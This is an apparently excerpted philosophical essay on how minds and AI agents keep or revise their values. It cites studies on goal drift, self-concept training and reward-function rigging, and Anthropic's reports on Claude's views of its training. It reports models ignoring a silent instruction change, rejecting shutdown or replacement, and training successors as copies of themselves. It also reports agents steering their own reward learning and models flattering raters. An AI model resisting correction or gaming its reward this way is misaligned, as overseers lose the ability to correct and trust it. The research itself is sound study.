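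Agents can also change in ways that nobody intended to affect their values. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents that retrain themselves, store experiences, build tools or reorganise how they work. Self-training made models less safe even when the data they generated contained nothing openly unsafe. The paper suggests that agents with memories rely too much, and too uncritically, on past experience. Its countermeasures helped, but in at least one case they didn't fully restore safety.

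### Drift without an edit

An agent can also drift from its goal while its instructions stay the same. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using tasks with more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and something in the environment pushed them towards a different goal.

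Newer models resist this much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulation from the earlier work in which an agent manages a portfolio of shares. Its instructions tell it to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. The researchers calculated drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget.

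An agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, drift stayed at about zero for every model except the older GPT-4o mini.

The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked them to continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where the agent had to pursue lower emissions for 32 steps and then return to profit, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already held.

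A record can also stop an agent from accepting a legitimate change. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions, without a message announcing the change. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Sonnet that reasons at length mostly did too.

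These goals were instructions rather than final values, and the main tests used only ten runs per condition. Preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited record depends a lot on the setting. Even so, handing work from one agent to another is normal in software, and would be normal for digital minds that copy themselves. A careful copy that took over a careless copy's files might continue its mistakes even if nobody had edited either copy.

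### Asking models about changes to themselves

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find out whether a model that reconsiders its aims would keep them. They worried that a model might behave well only because it had never examined its aims. To carry out long projects, it would need to learn to reconsider plans that weren't working, and this might one day lead it to drop the aim that had kept it safe.

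The researchers tested two parts of this idea on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In the first test, the models began solving quadratic equations by a method that couldn't work, and the researchers checked whether they switched methods at about the point where they would say, if asked, that they should. GPT-4 roughly did, and GPT-3.5 didn't. The second test used cards from the game Dominion to look for cycles, in which a model prefers card A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with such preferences could pay a little for each swap and end up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5, and when the researchers showed it one, it chose to remove it every time.

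This suggested that more capable models would be more likely to make their preferences consistent once they noticed a conflict. But both models are now old, and wanting consistent opinions about playing cards is very different from wanting to revise one's values. Since then, Stroganov's experiment has given models something real to edit, and researchers have asked models directly about changes to their goals.

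Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained separate versions of five models on different accounts of what the word "I" refers to: the model's weights, a single running process, a family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. For each account they used 1,200 short dialogues, which they filtered to remove any wish, intention or value judgment. They then asked each version whether it would approve a proposal to end or replace one of these five things, when nothing else would change and its work would not suffer.

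Every trained version was more likely than the untrained models to reject the loss of whatever it had learned to call itself. The rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for versions that had learned to call themselves the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to the other changes mostly fell.

Bostrom argued that a mind protects its goals because it can achieve more by keeping them. Here, some of the resistance came just from a description of what the model was. As he would predict, the models that identified with a goal also put little weight on their own survival. They approved 95% of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy, compared with 47% for the untrained models.

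Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the untrained models chose one that would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their preferences did so in 41% of cases, and in 43% they chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves.

All of these were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations. No model had access to its weights or to a real successor, and each version came from a single training run. The models were also told during training that changing their preferences would make them a different individual, so they may have been playing a role they had just learned. What a model says about a value edit is weak evidence of what it would do if it could make or block one. Experiments on resistance to retraining provide somewhat more direct evidence because they examine how a model behaves when it believes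 that training will change it.

### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Developers have begun to publish their models' answers to questions about their training. In *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic reports giving four of its models the full text of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have, and asking each model 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in the first sentence of every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently said yes, but only after working through its doubts. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48% of its answers and Haiku 4.5 in 16%.

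In all 25 answers, Mythos Preview also pointed out that the document, or something like it, had presumably shaped the values the model was using to judge it. Opus 4.6 raised this in 13 of its 25. The answer Anthropic quotes ends with the question "How much can my 'yes' mean?" That is milder than saying the endorsement is worth little, and in the same answer the model said the values felt like its own. Its doubt is reasonable, since training that instils a value can also instil approval of it, but training may have produced the doubt just as much as the "yes".

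Anthropic also had Opus 4.6 interview Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its situation, around 50 times each. In 83% of the interviews, Mythos Preview warned that training might have made its self-reports unreliable. When it explained why, it usually said that Anthropic had an interest in what it reported. In 78% of its explanations, it said that even if training had made it truly content, perhaps it shouldn't be. Anthropic compares this to a person who has adapted to abuse. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, except that here someone other than the mind itself changes its preferences.

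The model consistently wanted some say in its training, but explicitly did not want a veto. In three longer interviews, researchers gave it internal documents about its development and asked what it would not consent to. In at least two of them, it objected to changes in its values that Anthropic did not disclose to the people using it, and to training in faulty environments that might alter its values in ways it didn't endorse. It was also concerned that Anthropic had trained traits such as emotional security into it directly. People usually develop these traits by reflecting on their experiences, so it thought its own versions might be less robust.

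Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5. The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to choose between a change that would benefit models, such as more say in their training, and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work. It chose the change for models 47% of the time when the question was neutral and 80% when it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The figure rose to 90% when a note added that training might have led models to undervalue their own welfare.

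## Can a mind protect its values and still find out that they are wrong?

A mind's approval of its own values doesn't show that they are right. To find out whether they are, the mind has to consider arguments and evidence that might change what it wants. Goal-content integrity gives it a reason to avoid them, since a sound argument could end Ines's donations just as a mistake with an editing tool could.

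### One inquiry, two minds

Suppose Ines is choosing between two values. Under value A, suffering matters in any creature that can feel it, while under value B it matters only in beings that can plan their own lives. She is 80% confident in A and 20% in B. She will succeed at whichever she acts on, and success is worth 100 if that value is right. She can give up 5 to carry out an inquiry that will settle the question, and she will then adopt the value it supports.

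If Ines's final goal is to promote whichever value is right, acting on A now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Inquiring first guarantees that she acts on the right value, so it is worth 100 − 5 = 95. But if her final goal is to promote A itself, acting now is worth 100. Inquiring first is then worth only 80 − 5 = 75, because it would leave her with A four times in five.

| What Ines finally wants | Acting on A now | Inquiring first |
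|---|---|---|
| Whatever is right | 80 | 95 |
| A | 100 | 75 |

These two versions of Ines behave identically until someone offers them the inquiry. They give to the same sanctuaries and would state the same odds of being wrong. If p is their confidence in A, the first expects to gain 100(1 − p) − 5 by inquiring, and the second expects to lose 100(1 − p) + 5. At 60% confidence, the first expects to gain 35 and the second expects to lose 45. The less confident the second version is in A, the more it expects to lose by inquiring.

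The first Ines's gain is an ordinary case of the value of information. Bostrom notes that this value is never negative in standard models, which assume that other agents can't see into the mind that is learning. That assumption might not hold for digital minds. If Ines's friends at the sanctuaries could see that she was reconsidering whether hens matter, they might stop trusting her before she reached any conclusion.

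The second Ines has reason to avoid only being converted by the knowledge, not learning it. If she could read the result without being converted, she would lose only the 5. So she might seal her concern for animals before studying the question. She could then learn that she was wrong and go on exactly as before.

Most people are probably a mixture of the two. Let w be the weight Ines gives to being right, and 1 − w the weight she gives to A for its own sake. Her gain from inquiring is then 15w − 25(1 − w) = 40w − 25, which is positive only if w is above 0.625. If she cared equally about hens and about being right, she would still decline to inquire.

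### Learning more about what you already want

Some inquiries are safe even for the second Ines, because she learns more about A without replacing it. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a theorem about such inquiries in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In their model, an agent distinguishes different ways of carrying out an option that it had treated as a single thing.

For example, Ines might value a donation to a sanctuary at 50 without having thought about whether the sanctuary will use it to rescue more hens or treat the sick ones it has. She expects that on reflection one use will seem worth 70 to her and the other 30, but she doesn't know which. The average is 50, so she has no reason to expect that thinking will change her opinion of donations in general. But once she has thought, she can pick the use worth 70 and gain 20.

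The theorem requires that the agent's present valuation equal the valuation it expects to hold later, on average, and that it think the versions might differ in value. Under those conditions, refining the option it currently likes best always has a positive expected value if the refining uses no resources. If each round of thought uses resources and adds less value than the one before, the agent should stop when the next round would use resources worth more than the value it adds. If successive rounds would gain Ines 20, 10 and 4 and each use resources worth 5, she should do two, for a net gain of 20.

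Refinement can also remove a conflict between two values. Ines wants to help the hens and to sleep at night, and she may think she must either keep her concern or delete it. On closer inspection, keeping it might include letting a friend read the distressing reports for her, which could be better for both the hens and her sleep. London and Mohseni claim only that an agent who considers such an option possible has some chance of finding one, not that one always exists. In their example of a conflict between two people, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, then discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

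However, London and Mohseni cover only changes that make existing commitments more precise. They exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences, so they give the second Ines no reason to risk being converted to B.

It can be hard to tell whether a person's values have changed or only their beliefs about those values. Bostrom's explanation of why humans let their values drift, that we often don't know precisely what they are, depends on this distinction. A man who gives up meat at forty may have acquired a new value, or he may have worked out what he had cared about since childhood. In the second case, if he had guarded his values at thirty by refusing to think about animals, he would have protected a mistaken belief about what he valued. Bostrom also mentions that people may revise their beliefs about what they value because they need to present themselves differently. A man who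 moves to a town full of vegetarians might come to believe that he has always cared about animals because the belief helps him fit in.

### Present values as evidence

One option is to build a mind like the first Ines, which treats its present values as evidence about what it should want. Its final value would be to do whatever is right, or whatever fits some other description, and A would be its best current guess at what that is. Goal-content integrity would then lead the mind to protect its aim of getting the answer right, which would give it a reason to examine the guess.

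Yudkowsky (2001) gives an early version of this idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He imagines a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight violently over whether people should drive on the right or the left. Each side treats its answer as a moral principle, though it holds that position because it wants to prevent accidents and believes its side of the road is safer. An AI that copied the values of Dexter programmers would keep everyone on the right even if that killed more people, but an AI that understood why they wanted this could look at the accident figures and switch if the left was safer.

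Yudkowsky goes further and describes a perfect AI that would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant. If someone later wrote a better book based on a completely different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself along those lines. He presents this as an ideal and sets aside the trade-offs, including the possibility that an AI so responsive to philosophical argument might have a more fragile morality.

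*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) offers a more definite target, the CEV that the post about Putin relied on. Yudkowsky expected to revise his account soon, but its central idea has lasted. An AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together" (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). It would then act on the wishes that converged.

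Present values matter here because the extrapolation starts from them, but they can be wrong. A man who wants revenge might not want it if he knew the full story. In the later statement in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the imagined people also have better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. This helps someone who wishes he were less angry. But it also lets people edit themselves within the extrapolation, so the target is only as good as the rules for those edits. Gandhi could take his hundred pills there, one at a time, and the AI would act on the result.

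Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives the idea a mathematical form, which LessWrong's *Value learning* summarises. Dewey gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and probabilities for them that depend on everything the agent has done and observed. Write h for a complete history, from the agent's origin to its end, and U for one of the functions in the pool. The agent chooses the action a with the highest total

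Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | a) × Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U | h) × U(h).

It uses every function in the pool to score each future the action might lead to, and weights each score by how probable that function would be if that future came about.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* applies the rule to a drone that brings you a sandwich. Suppose the drone gives equal weight to two functions, one that rewards delivery to your home and one that rewards delivery to your workplace. If a correct delivery is worth 1, guessing is worth 0.5 on average. Messaging you to ask where you are raises that to almost 1, so the drone has a reason to learn which function it should follow.

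Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that the formula defers most of the problem, because nobody knows how to specify what makes one utility function the right one, or how the probabilities should change with experience. Your reply settles which function is right for the drone, but Ines has no such message to wait for.

### Two ways to build a bad learner

Someone could install A in a mind, along with a mechanism that writes B over it when the evidence for B becomes strong enough. The mind would appear to learn its values, but it would want only A until the replacement, like the second Ines. If it foresaw the replacement, it would have a reason to avoid the evidence or switch off the mechanism. Everitt and colleagues gave this warning about their realistic agent.

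Dewey's agent doesn't have this fault, because it scores each future with the functions that would be probable in that future. But the hedonistic chess player, which gave itself perfect scores, did much the same. Dewey's agent avoids that result only if the probabilities follow the evidence and the agent can't influence them. If it can influence them, it has a reason to "learn" whichever value is easiest to satisfy.

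Stuart Armstrong had already examined this danger in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). Armstrong, Leike and colleagues treated it more fully in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They score complete histories with reward functions, and call a learning process riggable if the agent can steer it.

### Which parent should the child ask?

Their main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. She will ask one parent and accept the answer. Her reward function gives her 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because the banker goal is easier to satisfy.

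A learning process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment, which its actions can reveal but not change. Write R for a reward function and μ for a possible environment. The probability of R after a history h must then have the form

P(R | h) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities given a complete history h. The process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on, and riggable otherwise.

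The child's question can be of any of these kinds, depending on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes | If she asks her mother | If she asks her father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Unriggable, but influenceable |
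| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If her parents agree, asking either one tells her an answer that was settled before she asked. But if she knows they disagree and what each will say, she learns nothing by asking, and her choice of parent decides her career. Her mother will say banking, which pays 10, so she will ask her mother.

She would ask her mother even if doing so reduced her reward. Suppose that asking her mother reduces it by 1, whichever career is right. The child expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her mother and 1 from asking her father, so she still asks her mother. Yet this leaves her worse off by both reward functions. A would-be banker gets 9 instead of 10, and a would-be doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never makes a choice that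 is certain to be worse by every reward function it might adopt. Every riggable process can lead to such a choice under some relabelling of the reward functions.

In the middle case, the child's choice doesn't move the average, but it still decides her career whenever her parents disagree. Another example from the paper shows how harmful this can be. An agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. White and black still each have a 50% chance of being the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

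### Refusing to ask

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. Each agent could ask its father, who was nearby, or its mother, who was further away, which career was right. It could also collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move took 0.1 off its score. If it reached either prize without asking, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right.

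In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". Asking would have committed it to the stethoscope, so it went straight for the money without asking. It credited itself with half of 10, minus a penalty of 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. Under the reward function it knew it would have learned by asking, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

In another version, the agent already knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". It still went to its mother first, because it could not count as a banker until she had said so, and then walked back for the money. The detour lowered its score to 9.5, from the 9.9 it would have got by going straight to the money.

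People do both of these things. Someone who suspects she should give up an enjoyable habit may avoid reading about it, and someone who wants permission may consult the friend who always gives it. Suppose Ines knows that one adviser will defend her interest in chess and another will defend the hens. If she lets the first adviser's answer settle what she should value, she has adopted a convenient value by asking a question. Her log might contain no edit, and she could sincerely describe the episode as moral inquiry.

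### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't alter what was written, so it can only find out what the envelope contains. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own message. The solution is to refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in, but that gives it no information about what would have been there.

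Designers choose a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. The repaired agent therefore treated her answer as correct, and went straight to the money when it already knew what she would say. When the two parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected an average reward of 5.2 but scored 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the repaired agent scored 5.0.

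The repair keeps the agent from choosing its own answer, but it doesn't show that the mother was right. Armstrong and colleagues chose her as the standard, and if the father had been the better guide, the repaired agent would have been reliably wrong. They also warn that designers would have to define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

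This is awkward for a long reflection, because people would presumably want to argue about the method as well as the conclusions. They can't correct a bad method if they lock it in at the start, but if they leave it open, anyone who wants a particular answer can campaign for the method most likely to produce it.

Ines might adopt a version of the envelope by aiming at whatever she would have concluded if she had never edited herself. Her edits couldn't change that answer. But she would have to estimate it, and after many edits she might estimate it badly. She might also have edited herself in order to think better, in which case the unedited Ines would be the worse judge.

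### Must a complex goal stay open to revision?

Some philosophers think the second Ines, who has a fixed final value and understands exactly what it is, is unrealistic. Petersen argues that any fairly complex goal needs interpretation. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, or if nobody has paper left to clip. Designers can't answer all such questions in advance, so a capable mind would have to learn what its goal is, and he thinks this amounts to reasoning about the goal.

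Petersen himself raises an obvious difficulty, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If a mind revises its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the mind hasn't learned anything. The first Ines can accept the first half, since her standard is whatever is right and A was only her guess at it. Petersen instead thinks a mind can revise its goals by making its beliefs and desires fit together, and that this requirement is too formal to count as a goal. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we needn't suppose that happiness was his final goal all along.

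Petersen tries to get from here to ethics. A mind that plans coherently must expect to cooperate with its future selves. For software, there may be no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a descendant, so the mind will think in terms of a thread of connected goals, which also extends back to the people who made it. A mind built to make paperclips would therefore try to work out why its makers wanted them, and would make useful ones. Since its makers' goals are connected to other people's, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals.

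The argument seems weakest where it moves from a mind's successors to its predecessors. A mind has an instrumental reason to care what its successors want, because they can carry out its plans. Its predecessors' intentions may help it interpret an unclear instruction, but that doesn't give it a reason to share their other concerns. Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and concedes that his reasoning might not apply at all to a mind with a simple, precisely defined goal.

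Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, doubts that any goal could be so precise. Engineers could specify a paperclip's dimensions in metres, but scientists define the metre using light, a vacuum and the second, and those terms depend on physical theories that could change. He compares an old goal to an order that mentions phlogiston, a substance chemists once used to explain fire. Someone who received the order today would have to choose between what the sender meant and what the sender would have meant if they had known modern chemistry.

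This argument is strong when applied to uploads. Ines might discover that a company is running crude simulations of hens. The simulations react to injury but have almost none of the structure of a hen's brain. She values preventing suffering in any creature that can feel it, but that doesn't settle whether the simulations can. If she refuses to think about the question for fear of changing her values, she will still treat the simulations as if they can suffer or as if they can't, but with no reason for her choice.

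Defenders of goal-content integrity can reply that she would be interpreting the same value. Totschnig grants that the wording might stay the same, but thinks this would mean little if a mind far more capable than ours came to understand the words in ways we couldn't predict. He acknowledges that how much would change is a matter of judgment.

Totschnig's second, more ambitious argument is that a mind with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal gets its authority from some value it is supposed to serve, and so would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Defenders usually answer that people change their ultimate goals because human psychology is messy, and that we shouldn't expect the same of a well-designed AI. A more direct reply is that a mind can understand what would justify a goal without wanting its own goals to be justified. The second Ines could understand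 the whole argument and still want only A. Totschnig's argument works only if a mind cares whether its goals are valid, and only the first Ines does.

### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

The discussion of Ines's 20% doubt has so far assumed that there is something for her to be wrong about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, her inquiry resembles research into any other difficult subject. Her values could then be mistaken even if she has never edited them and everyone she knows shares them. The first Ines would therefore have a good reason to give up 5 to find out.

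Moral facts wouldn't help the second Ines, who would still prefer 100 to 75. Some realists think that nobody could fully understand a moral fact without being moved by it. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, a mind could be extremely intelligent and still lack the ability to understand such facts. A mind could also stop reading if it foresaw that understanding a moral fact would change its values.

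Kant and his followers look for morality in the nature of practical reason. If being a consistent agent made one ethical, a mind could discover its errors by finding inconsistencies in its own plans. Petersen reports the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly consistent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Such a mind could search for contradictions for a thousand years without becoming less cruel.

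If there are no moral facts of either sort, Ines could still be wrong about what she would endorse after learning more and thinking clearly, and her target could be something like extrapolated volition. But the target would then depend on her, and two honest minds might have different ones. An edit could also change the target along with her beliefs about it. If "right" means whatever Ines would endorse on reflection, and she edits herself to endorse chess, then chess becomes right for her and the learning process is riggable. To avoid this, she has to tie the target to a particular version of herself, such as the one before the edit, and she may find it hard to justify giving that version the final word.

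If she rejects even that standard, she can discover only that some of her beliefs are false or that her values conflict. For example, she might learn from the inquiry that hens feel less than she thought, but she couldn't learn that she was wrong to care about feeling.

Ines can decide whether to inquire before settling all this. Suppose she wants to do what is right if anything is, and would be content with A if nothing is. Let q be the probability she gives to there being moral facts, and keep her 80% confidence in A if there are. Acting now is worth 80q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 20q. Inquiring is worth 95 whatever q is, assuming the inquiry would also show her if there were no moral facts. She should therefore inquire if q is above 0.25. Even if she thought moral realism was probably false, a one-in-three chance that it was true would be reason enough to inquire.

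## How can a considered change of values be told from a corrupted one?

Suppose Ines makes the inquiry and no longer cares about hens afterward. She may have learned that she was wrong, or her thinking may have gone wrong during the inquiry. Either way, she could feel that she finally sees the matter clearly. The obvious test is to ask her whether she approves of the change, which we can do both before and after it.

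### Two questions, four answers

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves beforehand** | Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something. He listens for weeks and comes to love it. | Derek wants above all to be a poet. He becomes one and can't stand the life. |
| **Disapproves beforehand** | Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories. An AI system shows him some, and he becomes a believer who wants more. | A hardware fault makes an upload contemptuous of her friends, and she wishes it hadn't. |

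Daniel's case comes from *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts by Nora Ammann. Bob's and Derek's cases come from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which adapts Derek's from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Approving of a change in one's values both before and after it is usually a good sign, but it doesn't rule out corruption. MacAskill's zealot, who makes himself unshakeably certain of his religion, wanted that certainty beforehand and is delighted with it afterwards. A person can also dislike a well-reasoned change at both times. Ines might study wild animals and reluctantly conclude that their suffering matters as much as hens' suffering does. Years later, she still wishes she could watch a nature film in peace. Yet this may be the best-reasoned change of her life, because she had a strong motive to find a flaw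 in the argument.

When the two answers differ, somebody has to decide which one counts. Carroll and colleagues show how much this decision matters with a model in which a person has several possible states of mind, each with its own scores for what an AI system might do. Bob's original self scores each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, and his converted self scores it at +100. If an AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the total is −100 after the first, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. The AI will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

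Even with exact scores from before and after a change of values, we can't tell whether the change was a good one. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the same numbers would fit a boy who hates books and a teacher who keeps giving him books until he loves them.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules an AI could follow when the preferences of the person it serves may change, and finds a fault in each.

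| Which preferences does the AI serve? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | It converts Bob, given three steps |
| Those he has at the end | It converts Bob, given one step |
| Those he had at the start | It keeps Derek writing poetry after he has come to hate it |
| Those he would have had at each moment without the AI | It can't help him improve on that course, and may still push Derek into poetry |
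| Those he has at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Often it can do nothing |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | It feeds people clickbait |
| One set that its designers consider correct | Someone has to pick the set, and serving it may still change him |
| Every set he could come to have | Often it can do nothing |

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition belongs in the seventh row. The last rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Let EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the total that a person in state of mind θ would expect from the AI's policy π, and let π<sub>0</sub> be the policy of doing nothing. The AI may follow π only if

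EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>0</sub>) for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be made better for one state of mind without becoming worse for another. This protects Bob, because his original self vetoes every exposure, but it would leave the boy without his books. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either help only where help is unambiguous or make hard judgments about which influence is acceptable.

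### Approval that comes with the edit

An edit can change Ines's opinion of the edit. If she can set her concern for hens to zero, then presumably she or anyone else with access to her preferences can also make her glad of the change.

Ines's later approval of her change in values is weaker evidence that the change was considered if an edit could also have made her approve. Suppose, using invented figures, that her change is equally likely to have been considered or accidental damage, and that people approve of 90% of considered changes and 30% of accidental ones. If Ines approves, the chance that hers was considered rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If the alternative is instead an edit that always makes her approve, the chance is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%, slightly below the initial 50%.

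*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the same point about whole methods of reflection. Someone who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. So a person's approval of the method that changed them is weak evidence that the method is good. Claude Mythos Preview had a similar doubt about its own endorsement of its constitution.

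Developers already rely on this kind of approval. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles the rule that serves a person's final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

### What she couldn't have understood beforehand

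Later approval is easy to produce, so it is a poor test of a change in values. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why relying on what Ines thought before the change also falls short. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way no description could. Nobody learns the taste of durian from a description, for example. Other experiences change a person's core preferences, and some do both. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time.

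Ines has never been indifferent to hens. When she considers an edit that would make her indifferent, she can predict what she would stop doing, but perhaps not how her life would seem to her. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, distinguish two difficulties. If her own experience is part of what she is trying to evaluate, she has no good evidence about it in advance. And if she expects her preferences to change, it is unclear whether only her present ones should count.

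Paul answers that a person can rationally choose such an experience only if she values the discovery itself, whether it turns out to be pleasant or awful. Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's *Transformative Experience*, finds this surprising, because one would expect that a person could rationally refuse to become a vampire. He seems right about many refusals. Someone can object to what vampires do to other people without knowing what it is like to be one. Ines can likewise refuse the edit for the hens' sake. Paul's difficulty matters more when she is inclined to accept, because she would be approving an outlook that she doesn't yet understand.

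In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes how people can work towards a value that they only partly grasp. Daniel has what she calls proleptic reasons for listening to jazz. He has an inkling that it contains something worthwhile, and he knows the inkling is incomplete. His understanding grows with each concert, and he can decide each time whether what he now hears justifies going on. A one-minute edit gives Ines no such opportunities. (She could send a trial copy ahead and ask it what indifference is like, but then the answer would come from the changed mind.)

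But changing values in stages isn't enough. Gandhi could reconsider after every pill, and he still took the next one. Daniel's ability to judge jazz improves as he goes, while each pill removes some of the pacifism Gandhi needs to judge the pills. It can be hard to know which is happening, because a cult recruit probably also feels that he understands a little more each week.

### Looking at how it happened

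Ammann assesses changes in values by their legitimacy, which concerns how a value changed, not whether the new value is good. The term comes from political philosophy. People can accept that a government gained power properly without liking its policies. Ammann wants AI systems to avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values without preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann compares Daniel with Elsa, who joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques until Elsa loves jazz too. Ammann thinks the main difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its direction. In another case, a recommendation system shows Finley video after video about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system exists largely to make money and may exploit compulsive habits.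 Ammann considers this case partly legitimate and partly not. She presents her account as a starting point.

One could also ask whether the person can state the reasons for her new view. This would catch a member of a cult who can only repeat slogans. It wouldn't catch Ines when her employer's assistant has talked her out of caring about hens, because the assistant gave her reasons. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her something, and she could explain what. The test could also wrongly count Daniel's change as corrupted, because he may be unable to say what he now hears in the music.

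Carlsmith discusses a refinement he developed with Carl Shulman, which is to ask whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If it would have, as with an orator who could convince you of anything, its success shows very little. But people come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few of them would regard that love as corrupted. The test might also miss messages that take over a mind because of what they say, since no other content would have worked.

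The meat company profits if Ines stops caring about hens, which is a good reason to be suspicious, because it would have tried to change her mind whether or not its view was right. But somebody profits from most views, including true ones. If bean growers paid for the first careful study of pain in hens, a rule against interested parties would require Ines to ignore it. The rule would also miss corruption that benefits nobody, such as the hardware fault that made an upload despise her friends.

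It also matters whether a change can be undone. Ammann has a similar requirement, that people be able to change course. A reader of her post raised the case of a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. Someone might reasonably commit to crossing it, and might also accept a change of values that she couldn't interrupt. Ammann acknowledged that her standard would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she would accept that loss because she fears worse outcomes without the standard. Learning is often hard to undo as well, since Ines can't easily forget a sound argument. An edit with a restore button passes a test of reversibility even if the edit removes any wish to press the button.

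### A hundred copies of Ines

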